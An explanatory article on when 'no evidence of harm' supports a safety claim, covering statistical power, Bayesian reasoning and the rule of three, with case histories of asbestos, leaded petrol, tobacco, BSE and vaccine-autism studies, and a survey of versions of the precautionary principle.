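# "No evidence of harm" claims and the precautionary principle in risk regulation

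## When does "no evidence of harm" mean that something is safe?

Risk regulators decide which products and substances companies may sell, and on what terms, mostly with incomplete evidence. When people have worried about a product, officials and manufacturers have often replied that there is "no evidence of harm". They said this, or something close to it, about asbestos, leaded petrol, tobacco and beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), and all four were harmful. The best-known response to such cases is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it.

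"No evidence of harm" supports a claim of safety only when researchers have run studies that would very probably have detected the harm, and found none. The phrase is also true when nobody has looked for the harm, or when the studies were too small or too short to detect it, and a listener cannot tell from the phrase alone which of these is the case. Relying on it can protect a regulator from a false positive (treating something harmless as harmful), but it can also lead to a false negative (treating something harmful as harmless) if adequate studies are missing.

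### Null results and statistical power

A null result is a study's failure to find an effect, either because there is none or because the study could not have detected it. To judge which is more likely, a reader needs to know the study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Power rises with the number of people in the study and the size of the effect. It falls when the illness is common for other reasons, because a few extra cases are then hard to pick out. It also depends on latency, the time between exposure and the onset of the disease it causes. Cancers caused by asbestos take decades to appear, so a study that follows newly exposed workers for a few years has almost no power to detect them, however many workers it enrols.

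In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), the medical statisticians Altman and Bland showed how often medical researchers had overlooked this distinction. They cited a survey of 71 clinical trials that had found no significant difference between treatments, of which only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a difference in effectiveness as large as 50%. Their worst example was a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The trial needed 1,800 patients, according to a reported calculation, but the investigators enrolled 100. That gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real, which is no better than the chance of a false positive from two identical treatments under the usual threshold. The investigators still concluded that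 the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Small studies can also each miss an effect that becomes clear when their results are combined. Altman and Bland described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack, only five of which had found a statistically significant effect. When other researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors had by then overlooked the value of streptokinase, the main drug in the group, for years.

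These examples concern benefits, but the arithmetic is the same for harms, where Altman and Bland thought the mistake was more serious. They listed "no evidence" claims made in public health at the time, including claims about pesticide residues in drinking water, electromagnetic fields and leukaemia, and the transmission of BSE from cows. They advised asking first whether there is any information at all. If there is, the reader should look for the estimated size of the association and its confidence interval, because "not significant" alone can be very misleading when risks are small.

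### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on what a null result is worth. In words: the probability of harm after a null result depends on how probable harm was beforehand, and on how much likelier the null result is from a harmless product than from a harmful one. If both products would have given the same null result, the study has changed nothing. In symbols, let H stand for "the product is harmful" and N for "the study found no case":

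P(H | N) = P(N | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(N | H) × P(H) + P(N | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the probability that the product is harmful before the study, and P(H | N) is that probability after the study finds no cases. P(N | H) is the chance that the study finds no cases if the product is harmful, which in this simple setting is one minus the study's power.

Suppose that a product is equally likely to harm 1 user in 1,000 or nobody, and that the illness has no other cause. Researchers follow 300 users and see no cases. The probability of this result is 0.999^300, or about 74%, if the product is harmful, and 100% if it is harmless. The study therefore lowers the probability that the product is harmful from 50% to (0.74 × 0.5) / (0.74 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or about 43%. Despite this small change, a company could truthfully announce that a study of 300 people had found no evidence of harm.

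The same announcement would deserve far more trust if the study had followed 3,000 users. A harmful product would have only a 5% chance of producing no cases, and finding none would lower the probability that the product is harmful to about 5%. But suppose the illness takes 20 years to appear and the researchers followed users for only five. They would find no cases whether or not the product is harmful. The study would have no power, and the probability that the product is harmful would stay at 50% with 3,000 users or 3 million.

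The conclusion also depends on how likely harm seemed before the study. If experience with similar chemicals had suggested a 90% probability of harm, the clean result among 3,000 users (with adequate follow-up) would lower it only to about 31%. If the initial probability had been 10%, the same result would lower it to about 0.5%. Two people who start with different probabilities can therefore both reason correctly from the same study and still disagree about whether the product is safe.

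The example assumes that everyone knows how large the harm would be if it existed. Usually nobody does, so the practical question is how large the risk could be when no cases have been seen. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave a shortcut in 1983, now known as the rule of three: if no case appears among n people, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the risk at which a group of n people would have no cases only one time in 20. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and gave it as valid for more than 30 patients. Finding no cases among 300 people is compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 100, which would mean 10,000 people harmed if a million used the product.

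The ceiling is an upper limit on the risk, though, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warned that using upper limits to be conservative can backfire when they are used in a later decision. Suppose a hospital compares a new drug, with no bad reactions among 300 patients, with an old one known to harm 1 patient in 200. If it enters the new drug's risk as 1 in 100, it will keep the old drug, even if everything known about the new one's chemistry suggests a much lower risk. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information to set the starting probability, then considering the whole range of uncertainty that remains. The rule of three also doesn't account for latency, so the n people must be ones in whom the illness would have appeared by now.

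### When an argument from ignorance is reasonable

Philosophers call the step from "nobody has shown it" to "it is not so" the argument from ignorance, and textbooks, following John Locke, have long listed it as a fallacy. The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some versions are legitimate probabilistic reasoning, and that the textbook examples are merely weak, because of their content.

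A follow-up paper, *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005), compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. The drug argument becomes a good one once researchers have carried out a legitimate test, meaning one in which a toxic drug would have produced toxic effects. The quality of a test depends on its sensitivity, or statistical power, which is the chance that a toxic drug shows a toxic effect, and its selectivity, which is the chance that a harmless drug shows none.

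Sensitivity and selectivity explain why a positive finding so often outweighs a negative one. In the study of 300 users, sensitivity is 26%, and selectivity is 100% because the illness has no other cause. A single case would therefore have proved harm, while finding no cases raised the probability of safety only from 50% to 57%. According to Hahn and colleagues, if the starting odds are even, the positive argument is stronger whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than one, which they regard as common in clinical tests.

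Negative evidence also comes from files and reporting systems. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a staff picnic. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming and hear that Smith hasn't said he is not. That answer is uninformative if nobody has replied yet, but if everybody has replied, Smith is coming. Likewise, the strength of "We have received no reports of side effects" as evidence depends on what share of side effects would be reported.

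Ordinary people seem to weigh such arguments roughly as they should under the theory. In Oaksford and Hahn's experiment, participants were sensitive to whether a claim rested on one study or on 50. In the follow-up, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rated how convincing arguments were on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21, while positive arguments averaged only slightly higher than negative ones, at 4.53 against 4.27. If people can do this when they have the details, much of the trouble with "no evidence of harm" is probably that speakers leave out how many studies there were and what harms those studies could have detected.

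### The MMR vaccine and autism

People can also make the opposite error and treat a strong null result as if nobody had looked. The standard example is the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders in *The Lancet* and raised the possibility of a link with the vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. A study of 12 children without a comparison group could not have established a link, but in 1998 there was also little evidence against one, and researchers went on to investigate whether it existed.

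Danish researchers could test for a link between the MMR vaccine and autism without relying on volunteers or parents' memories. Denmark's national registers record vaccinations and psychiatric diagnoses under one personal number, which let them follow nearly every child. Madsen and colleagues (2002) followed all 537,303 children born in the country from 1991 to 1998, of whom 440,655 had received the vaccine and about 97,000 had not. They counted 316 children with autistic disorder. After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, the risk among vaccinated children was 0.92 times the risk among the unvaccinated, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24. Hviid and colleagues (2019) did the same for 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010. They counted 6,517 diagnoses of autism, and the ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.02.

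The upper ends of those intervals matter most, because they show the largest increase in risk that is still compatible with the data. That increase was 24% in the 2002 study and about 2% in the 2019 study, where 2% would mean two to three extra diagnoses a year per 100,000 children. Latency is much less of a problem here than with asbestos, because autism normally appears in childhood and the researchers followed the children through those years. The studies could still miss an effect in a small group of unusually vulnerable children. If the vaccine tripled the risk in one child in 100 and did not change it for the rest, the overall risk ratio would be 1.02. Hviid and colleagues checked the groups most likely to be vulnerable, including children with an autistic brother or sister, and found no consistent increase.

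On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page *Autism and Vaccines*. The 2024 version had reported no links between any vaccine ingredient and autism. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the change, as Koda reported for CNN. In the new version, the CDC wrote that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim" because research had "not ruled out" infant vaccines as a possible cause. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk, under an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

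The new wording is about infant vaccines, which are given before the first birthday, while MMR is given later. The CDC still acknowledges that the major reviews found no association between MMR and autism, with a high strength of evidence. It objects that the studies are observational, that they neglect vulnerable subgroups and that other countries vaccinate on different schedules. On subgroups, the CDC overlooks the ones that Hviid and colleagues examined. Observational studies can mislead, for instance if parents who notice early signs of autism avoid the vaccine, but the results for children with autistic siblings make that a less likely explanation of the null result.

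The CDC's argument is stronger for some infant vaccines. In 2012 the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence on the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link with autism, and a federal review in 2021 found no new studies. Hardly anyone had studied the question. By Bayes' rule, such thin evidence barely changes the probability of a link, and the CDC gives little reason to think that probability was high to begin with. It cites a correlation between rising autism diagnoses and the growing number of vaccinations, and possible mechanisms that it has yet to investigate. Saying that a link is "not ruled out" adds nothing, because no finite study, even one of ten million children, can reduce the upper limit on a risk to zero.

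The CDC revised the page again in the summer of 2026. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported on 24 July that the updated version still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. By mid-August, Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

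## What was said and what was known about asbestos, leaded petrol, tobacco and BSE?

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, histories in which governments and companies mostly failed to act on early signs of harm. Asbestos and BSE are among the 14 cases in the first volume (2001), and leaded petrol and tobacco smoke have chapters in the second (2013). The agency chose authors who knew the cases closely, and some had taken part in them. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on lead, did some of the decisive research on it, and David Gee, a co-author on both asbestos and lead, had visited asbestos plants as a trade union's safety adviser. The chapters are valuable for their documents and dates, but their judgements of companies and ministries come from one side of the dispute.

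### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos work was an easily demonstrated danger to health. Doctors had already attributed lung injuries to it, and a government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Her report appeared in the chief inspector's annual volume, which circulated widely among politicians and officials. According to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, nobody refuted the report or acted on it.

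In 1906 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital, told a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases about a 33-year-old patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man had said that he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started, and that the others had died at around 30. Murray said he had only the patient's word for this. He also reassured the inquiry that, from what he heard, employers now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

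Gee and Greenberg treat this testimony as an early case of confusing "no evidence of harm" with "evidence of no harm". Murray's recorded words are more careful, since he said only that the disease had become less likely. The worse failure was that nobody checked the patient's story. Even if one in five young workers had died of other causes in those 14 years, the chance of all nine workmates doing so was about one in two million, unless an infection such as tuberculosis had spread through the room. In the same year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among female asbestos textile workers, and officials largely ignored him too.

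British factory officials reviewed the dangers of asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and decided they had too little evidence for further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers stood to lose money if they underestimated the danger, which may be why they required less proof.

The first proper survey came in 1930. Two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, examined 363 asbestos workers and found that 25% had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by the dust. The rate was 66% among those employed for 20 years or more and zero among those employed for less than four years. A doctor who examined only recent recruits could truthfully have reported no evidence of harm. The true rate was probably higher, because the inspectors saw only current workers, not those who had left through ill health. In 1931 the government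 introduced the world's first asbestos dust controls, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought just two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

The link between asbestos and lung cancer took longer to establish. Turner Brothers, which ran a large asbestos factory in Rochdale, investigated three times and found no sign of it, but the company's doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the company asked an outside epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to study its workers' deaths. He found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the general population's risk of lung cancer, and he published the result in 1955 although the directors tried to suppress it. In 1960, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Of the 47 patients they traced, 45 had a history of exposure,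 and some had only played on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer appeared about 40 years later on average.

The industry could still answer that conditions had improved. Asbestos diseases take 20 to 40 years to appear, so they reflect the dust that people breathed decades earlier. When Doll published, few workers had spent 20 years in the cleaner conditions that followed the 1931 rules, so nobody could yet measure the risk of those conditions. By the time anyone could, employers would have cut dust levels again and could call the new results out of date too. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Because of it, people can always describe current exposure as safe, and no study can contradict them for decades. In 1964, researchers who had followed Doll's workers in the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory suggested that the hazards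 to life might have been "completely eliminated".

The reassurance was partly right, because less dust did mean less risk. But researchers have never found a safe level of asbestos exposure, so it was reasonable to infer from lower dust levels that fewer workers would die, but not that none would.

Defenders of asbestos also pointed to healthy old workers. After visiting Canadian mines in 1952, Turner Brothers' doctor reported that many men over 70 were still at work there, "active and vigorous". Gee heard the same argument in British plants in the 1980s, when workers told him about the pensioners who came to the annual party. Former colleagues who had died or were very ill did not come. A factory that killed half its workforce would still have plenty of healthy pensioners, so meeting them is very weak evidence of safety. Deane had explained this error in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy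 trade has its survivors and that only a comparison of death rates could give convincing proof of injury. That comparison requires tracing everyone who started work, including those who left.

As late as 1967, *The Lancet* opposed a complete ban because asbestos, which protects buildings from fire, "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". By then, most experts accepted that it caused mesothelioma, and many American oil refineries had used mineral wool as insulation since the 1940s and 1950s. France banned asbestos in 1997, and Britain and the EU followed in 1999. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected between 1969 and 2030.

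Asbestos deaths in Britain may only now be starting to fall. Asbestos still kills around 5,000 people a year there, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026). Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in 2024, down from an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) attributes most current mesothelioma deaths to heavy industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980, a period that began 20 years after Merewether and Price's survey.

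### Leaded petrol

In 1922, when General Motors wanted to sell petrol containing tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, the US Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered the effects on public health. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) quotes the reply from Thomas Midgley, the chemist who had discovered the additive's use. He wrote that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has been ...". He was still confident that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

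By late 1924 at least 11 workers had died at the three sites where the lead additive in petrol was made or studied. The US Bureau of Mines then published animal experiments that seemed to show no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for them, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, had the right to approve drafts. Critics including the dean of Harvard Medical School objected that the bureau had used too few animals and exposed them too briefly.

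The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who spoke for the industry, cited the lack of evidence of any risk to the public. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official whom Ethyl also paid as a consultant, argued that any poisonings should have come to light during 27 months of public use. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. If Henderson was right, 27 months without visible cases was weak evidence of safety.

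Several doctors at the conference wanted the companies to prove the additive safe before selling it. Kehoe argued that sales could continue until somebody demonstrated actual harm, a position later writers called the Kehoe paradigm. This approach could protect people only if somebody independent was looking for the harm.

The Surgeon General's committee had seven months to investigate leaded petrol, and studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In 1926 it reported that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel. It accurately described the limits of this null result, warning that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The companies sold leaded petrol with the committee's permission, but the Public Health Service did not continue the investigation. Needleman and Gee report that Ethyl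 and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of the additive until the 1960s, so none of that research was independent.

Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry financed, became the leading authority on lead. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant and found lead in both groups. When critics objected that everyone in the plant had breathed the fumes, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. He concluded that lead was natural in the human body and harmless at such levels. The geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 that he was wrong. Patterson and his colleagues used ice cores and ancient remains to estimate that modern people carried around 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe's comparison groups were contaminated too, so comparing them could hide harm that affected everyone. In 1966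 Kehoe still told a Senate committee that there was no evidence of danger to public health.

Needleman published evidence of harm from lead in 1979. He collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, because teeth store lead for years after it has left the blood, and found that children with high levels scored about five points lower on IQ tests. Industry called the difference small, but if a whole population's average IQ falls from 100 to 95, the share of people scoring below 70 roughly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share scoring above 130 falls by more than half.

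By then the United States was already reducing lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new pollution rules. American children's average blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000, although the removal of lead from food cans and house paint also helped. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

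### Tobacco

In 1950, research teams in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. In 1953, American researchers produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar. The main US tobacco companies responded on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not injurious to health, and that they would pay for research. After the earlier studies, it would have been plainly false to say that nobody had looked for harm or that there was "no evidence" of it, but the companies could keep saying "no proof" for as long as they chose what counted as proof.

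In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero describes how the industry used the same methods in the later dispute over second-hand smoke. Companies paid for research through organisations that looked independent, and industry lawyers helped to choose the projects. Some of these projects examined stress, diet or genes as other explanations for disease. Notes from an industry meeting in London in 1988 describe a plan to set up teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". Bero also reports that industry-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor even though their methods are not consistently worse. A reader therefore needs to know which questions the sponsor left out and which results it never published, as well as the statistical power of each study.

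The harm from second-hand smoke was easier to dispute than the harm from smoking because the effect on each person is smaller. A large European study in 1998 estimated that marriage to a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%, with a confidence interval from a 7% decrease to a 44% increase. The *Sunday Telegraph* reported that passive smoking did not cause cancer. This treated a statistically non-significant result as evidence of no effect, an error Altman and Bland had warned about three years earlier.

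Lawsuits later forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking for more than 50 years. She found that they had acknowledged internally that smoking caused disease while denying it in public. An appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009.

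### BSE

Government vets identified BSE in British cattle in November 1986. It resembled scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep that had never been known to harm people who ate the meat. The Ministry of Agriculture, which was responsible for both food safety and the prosperity of farmers, hoped that BSE would be equally harmless to people. Early in 1988 one of its senior officials accurately told colleagues in private that there was no evidence that people could catch the disease, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

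That February, officials advised the minister, John MacGregor, to have sick cattle destroyed and to compensate farmers, because butchers were still selling the meat. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, quote the minute in which he refused. He wanted to know where the offsetting savings would come from, and he thought the measure would hurt exports. He gave way in June, when a new expert committee insisted on the measure at its first meeting. In November 1989 the government also banned brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food. It chose organs that were easy to remove and had little commercial value, and its scientists knew that other tissues probably carried the infection too.

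In May 1990 the government's advisory committee on BSE told ministers that it "would not be justified to state categorically that there was no risk". That year scientists began to find that domestic cats could catch BSE from food. Cats do not catch scrapie, so BSE could infect species that scrapie could not. This greatly weakened the main reason for thinking people were safe. On 7 June the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told Parliament that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". He was treating the absence of known human cases as positive evidence of safety, which his advisers had just told the government it did not have.

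The claim that beef was perfectly safe then made it harder to reduce the risk, because any new rule would suggest that beef had not been safe and would invite questions about the tissues still on sale. In September 1989 a meeting discussed mechanically recovered meat, the scraps that machines strip from bones, often with nerve tissue attached. Those present recognised the possible danger and agreed not to raise it. In February 1990 environmental health officers asked that slaughterhouses cut the meat from cattle heads before opening the skull, so that brain tissue would not contaminate it. This would have cost little, but a senior official advised against it because people would next ask about spinal cords, and then about nerves and lymph nodes, which nobody could remove from a carcass.

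Reassurance also weakened enforcement of the existing rules. Inspectors who made unannounced visits to slaughterhouses in 1995 found 48% breaking the ban on infected organs. A representative of the enforcement staff said the staff had been hearing that there probably wasn't a problem anyway. A random survey of slaughtered cattle could have shown how many infected animals people were eating, but nobody in Britain carried one out until 1999, and that survey covered only cattle already barred from human food.

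On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. Doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in unusually young patients. The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded that the public "felt that they had been betrayed".

Phillips and his colleagues were nevertheless fairly lenient. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reported their conclusion that the government "did not lie to the public". They thought it had believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing alarm, and that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. The BSE Inquiry found that officials had not concealed the growing scientific doubts but had never told the public that transmission to humans now looked more likely. It criticised secrecy in the first months of the epidemic but rejected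 the charge that the ministry had favoured farmers over consumers.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think the inquiry's own evidence contradicts that last finding. They argue that the government covertly put beef sales and public spending ahead of health. The documents support them about the government's priorities, since MacGregor's refusal and the advice on cattle heads were both based on concerns about money, exports or public reaction. The documents do not show that ministers privately believed beef was dangerous, so the inquiry may be right that nobody lied about the risk. But Gummer misdescribed the evidence, even if he believed beef was safe.

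In 1999 nobody could say how many people would die of variant CJD. One expert's estimate ranged from about 100 further cases to a million. The actual number was close to the bottom of that range. By 10 February 2025 the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) had counted 178 British deaths, about 120 of them after 1999, and no patients were still alive. The low toll does not justify the reassurance of 1990, because ministers could not have known that deaths would be in the hundreds. But the worst forecasts from that period are poor guides to how many lives early action would have saved.

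The four assurances failed for different reasons. For decades British officials did not look properly for the harm from asbestos, and American officials left research on leaded petrol to the companies that sold it. Tobacco companies denied evidence that already existed. On BSE, advisers told ministers plainly what was still unknown, and the ministers hid that uncertainty from the public.

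## What does the precautionary principle require when evidence is missing?

### Four versions of the principle

West German scientists and officials developed the precautionary principle in the 1970s, when forests were dying and nobody could yet prove that air pollution was the cause. They called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from the German word for foresight. It allowed the government to act before it had full proof if the possible damage was serious or irreversible. According to the European Environment Agency, a 1985 report on the country's Clean Air Act set out the policy's other elements. They include research to detect hazards early, a general reduction of pollution, and proportionality, which means that a measure's cost must be reasonable relative to the harm it may prevent. Nothing in the list requires companies to prove that their emissions are harmless.

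Governments adopted the best-known wording of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. The principle requires little else. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much, and there is no rule about who must prove what.

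A group of 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists went much further in January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American campaign group, convened them at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement is reproduced in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They called for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious. They also wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. They did not mention cost, although they wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

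The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, needed a version of the precautionary principle that officials could apply without being accused of disguised protectionism. Its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires officials to first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as completely as they can. The principle applies if this evaluation leaves "reasonable grounds for concern" but the risk is still too uncertain to determine. Officials may then choose a measure such as a ban, a research programme or a public warning, or do nothing. They must weigh the costs and benefits of each option and revise any measure as new evidence arrives.

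Who bears the burden of proof depends on the product. Companies must show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers usually have to show that the product is dangerous, but the authorities can shift the burden to the producer case by case, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*.

Writers therefore distinguish a weak version of the principle from a strong one. Under the weak version, as in Principle 15, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Under the strong version, the authorities restrict an activity unless its proponent shows that it is safe, which is how SEHN explained the Wingspread statement. The Commission took the weak version as its general rule and kept the strong one for products that need approval before sale. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts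 think the principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. The strong version is thus a minority reading, though it is ordinary practice for medicines.

The two versions would have led to different decisions on leaded petrol. Under the weak version, American officials could not have rejected restrictions in 1926 merely because nobody had proved harm to the public, but they could have allowed the fuel after weighing its benefits against the danger. Under the strong version, General Motors could not have started selling it, because the company had no experimental data. But no company can prove that a product is safe until a regulator decides how small a risk is acceptable. Critics also call the strong version incoherent, because restrictions can cause harm too.

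### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How a regulator should respond to missing evidence depends on what is missing. In its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency distinguished risk, uncertainty and ignorance, and matched a type of action to each.

In this scheme, "risk" covers only cases where people know what the harm is and how probable it is. The agency's example is asbestos since 1965, and the matching action is prevention, such as eliminating exposure to the dust. Under "uncertainty", people know what the harm would be but cannot put a probability on it. The example is antibiotics in animal feed, which might breed resistant bacteria that then infect humans. The agency calls the matching action "precautionary prevention", which here means reducing people's exposure to the antibiotics before the probability is known.

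Under ignorance, nobody has thought of the harm. Before 1974 no scientist had suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could damage the ozone layer. Regulators can still take precautions in such cases, because some properties of a product would make any unforeseen harm worse. Enough was known about CFCs from the start to predict that they would last for many years and spread around the world, so any problem they caused would be slow to go away. A regulator could have limited them for that reason without knowing anything about ozone. The agency also recommends long-term monitoring and a variety of competing technologies, so that a hidden fault in one of them affects fewer people.

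Ignorance alone is a poor reason to restrict a product, because something is unknown about every new product. Regulators can better decide which products need the most caution by considering whether they persist and spread globally.

A substance can fall into all three categories at once because they describe knowledge of a particular harm. In 1950 asbestosis was an established risk, the link with lung cancer was uncertain, and mesothelioma was, by the agency's dating, still a matter of ignorance. A claim that year of "no evidence of harm" would have been wrong about asbestosis and misleading about lung cancer. It would have seemed true of mesothelioma, but it would not have protected workers.

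### How much proof is enough?

The level of proof is how much evidence of harm a regulator demands before acting. Scientists usually set theirs high. When there is no effect, they accept by convention only a 1 in 20 chance of finding one (a false positive), but they often tolerate a much larger chance of missing a real effect (a false negative). A regulator who borrows this standard treats false negatives as less important than false positives, perhaps without noticing.

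The European Environment Agency argues that the level of evidence needed to justify action should depend on the possible harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. Its 2013 chapter *More or less precaution?* quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who made a similar argument in 1965. Hill would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because a mistake would do no great harm. He wanted fair evidence before replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace, and very strong evidence before making people stop smoking or use a home fuel they disliked.

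John Snow, a London doctor, faced an easier choice during a cholera outbreak in 1854. He investigated 83 deaths around Golden Square, found that nearly all the victims had drunk from one water pump, and recommended removing its handle. Most medical authorities rejected his theory that water carried cholera, and Robert Koch didn't announce that he had found the bacterium until 30 years later. But if Snow had been wrong, the residents would only have had to fetch their water elsewhere.

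Legislators have set very different levels of proof. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a Swedish law of 1973 let regulators act against a chemical on a "scientific suspicion of risk" but required manufacturers to show safety beyond reasonable doubt. In 2013 the agency also assigned probabilities to such phrases, including 33–65% for "reasonable grounds for concern". The European Commission had given no such figure. A fixed range conflicts with the agency's own argument that the level of proof should vary with the costs, because a cheap measure against a very large loss can be worth taking at a probability far below 33%.

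### A worked example of proportionality

Suppose a measure costs C and would avert a loss of L if the suspected harm is real. If p is the probability that it is real, the measure pays on average when p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C ÷ L

A regulator who cannot estimate p precisely can still ask whether it is likely to be above this threshold.

In 1987 and the first half of 1988, British vets recorded about 1,200 cattle with visible signs of BSE, and farmers sold most of them for human food. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, compensating farmers for removing these animals would have cost about £1.5 million. In 1998 the forecast for public spending on the BSE crisis from 1996 to 2001 was £4.2 billion, most of it compensation to businesses. If removing the sick cattle had averted a tenth of that, or £420 million, it would have been worth its cost as long as the chance that BSE could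 infect people was above 1.5 ÷ 420, or about 0.4%.

The most drastic option was to slaughter almost the entire British herd, because almost all dairy herds had eaten suspect feed and most beef cattle came from dairy herds. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone put the cost at £12–15 billion. That is about three times the whole £4.2 billion, so by this calculation the slaughter would not have been worth its cost even if ministers had been certain that BSE could infect people.

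Ministers could not have done this calculation in 1988, because the £4.2 billion is known only in hindsight. The assumption that acting earlier would have averted a tenth of the spending may also be too high, since the government started removing sick cattle later in 1988 and the crisis still happened. If acting earlier had averted only a thousandth of the spending, the threshold would have been 36%. On the other hand, the forecast leaves out private losses, including beef exports worth £700 million a year.

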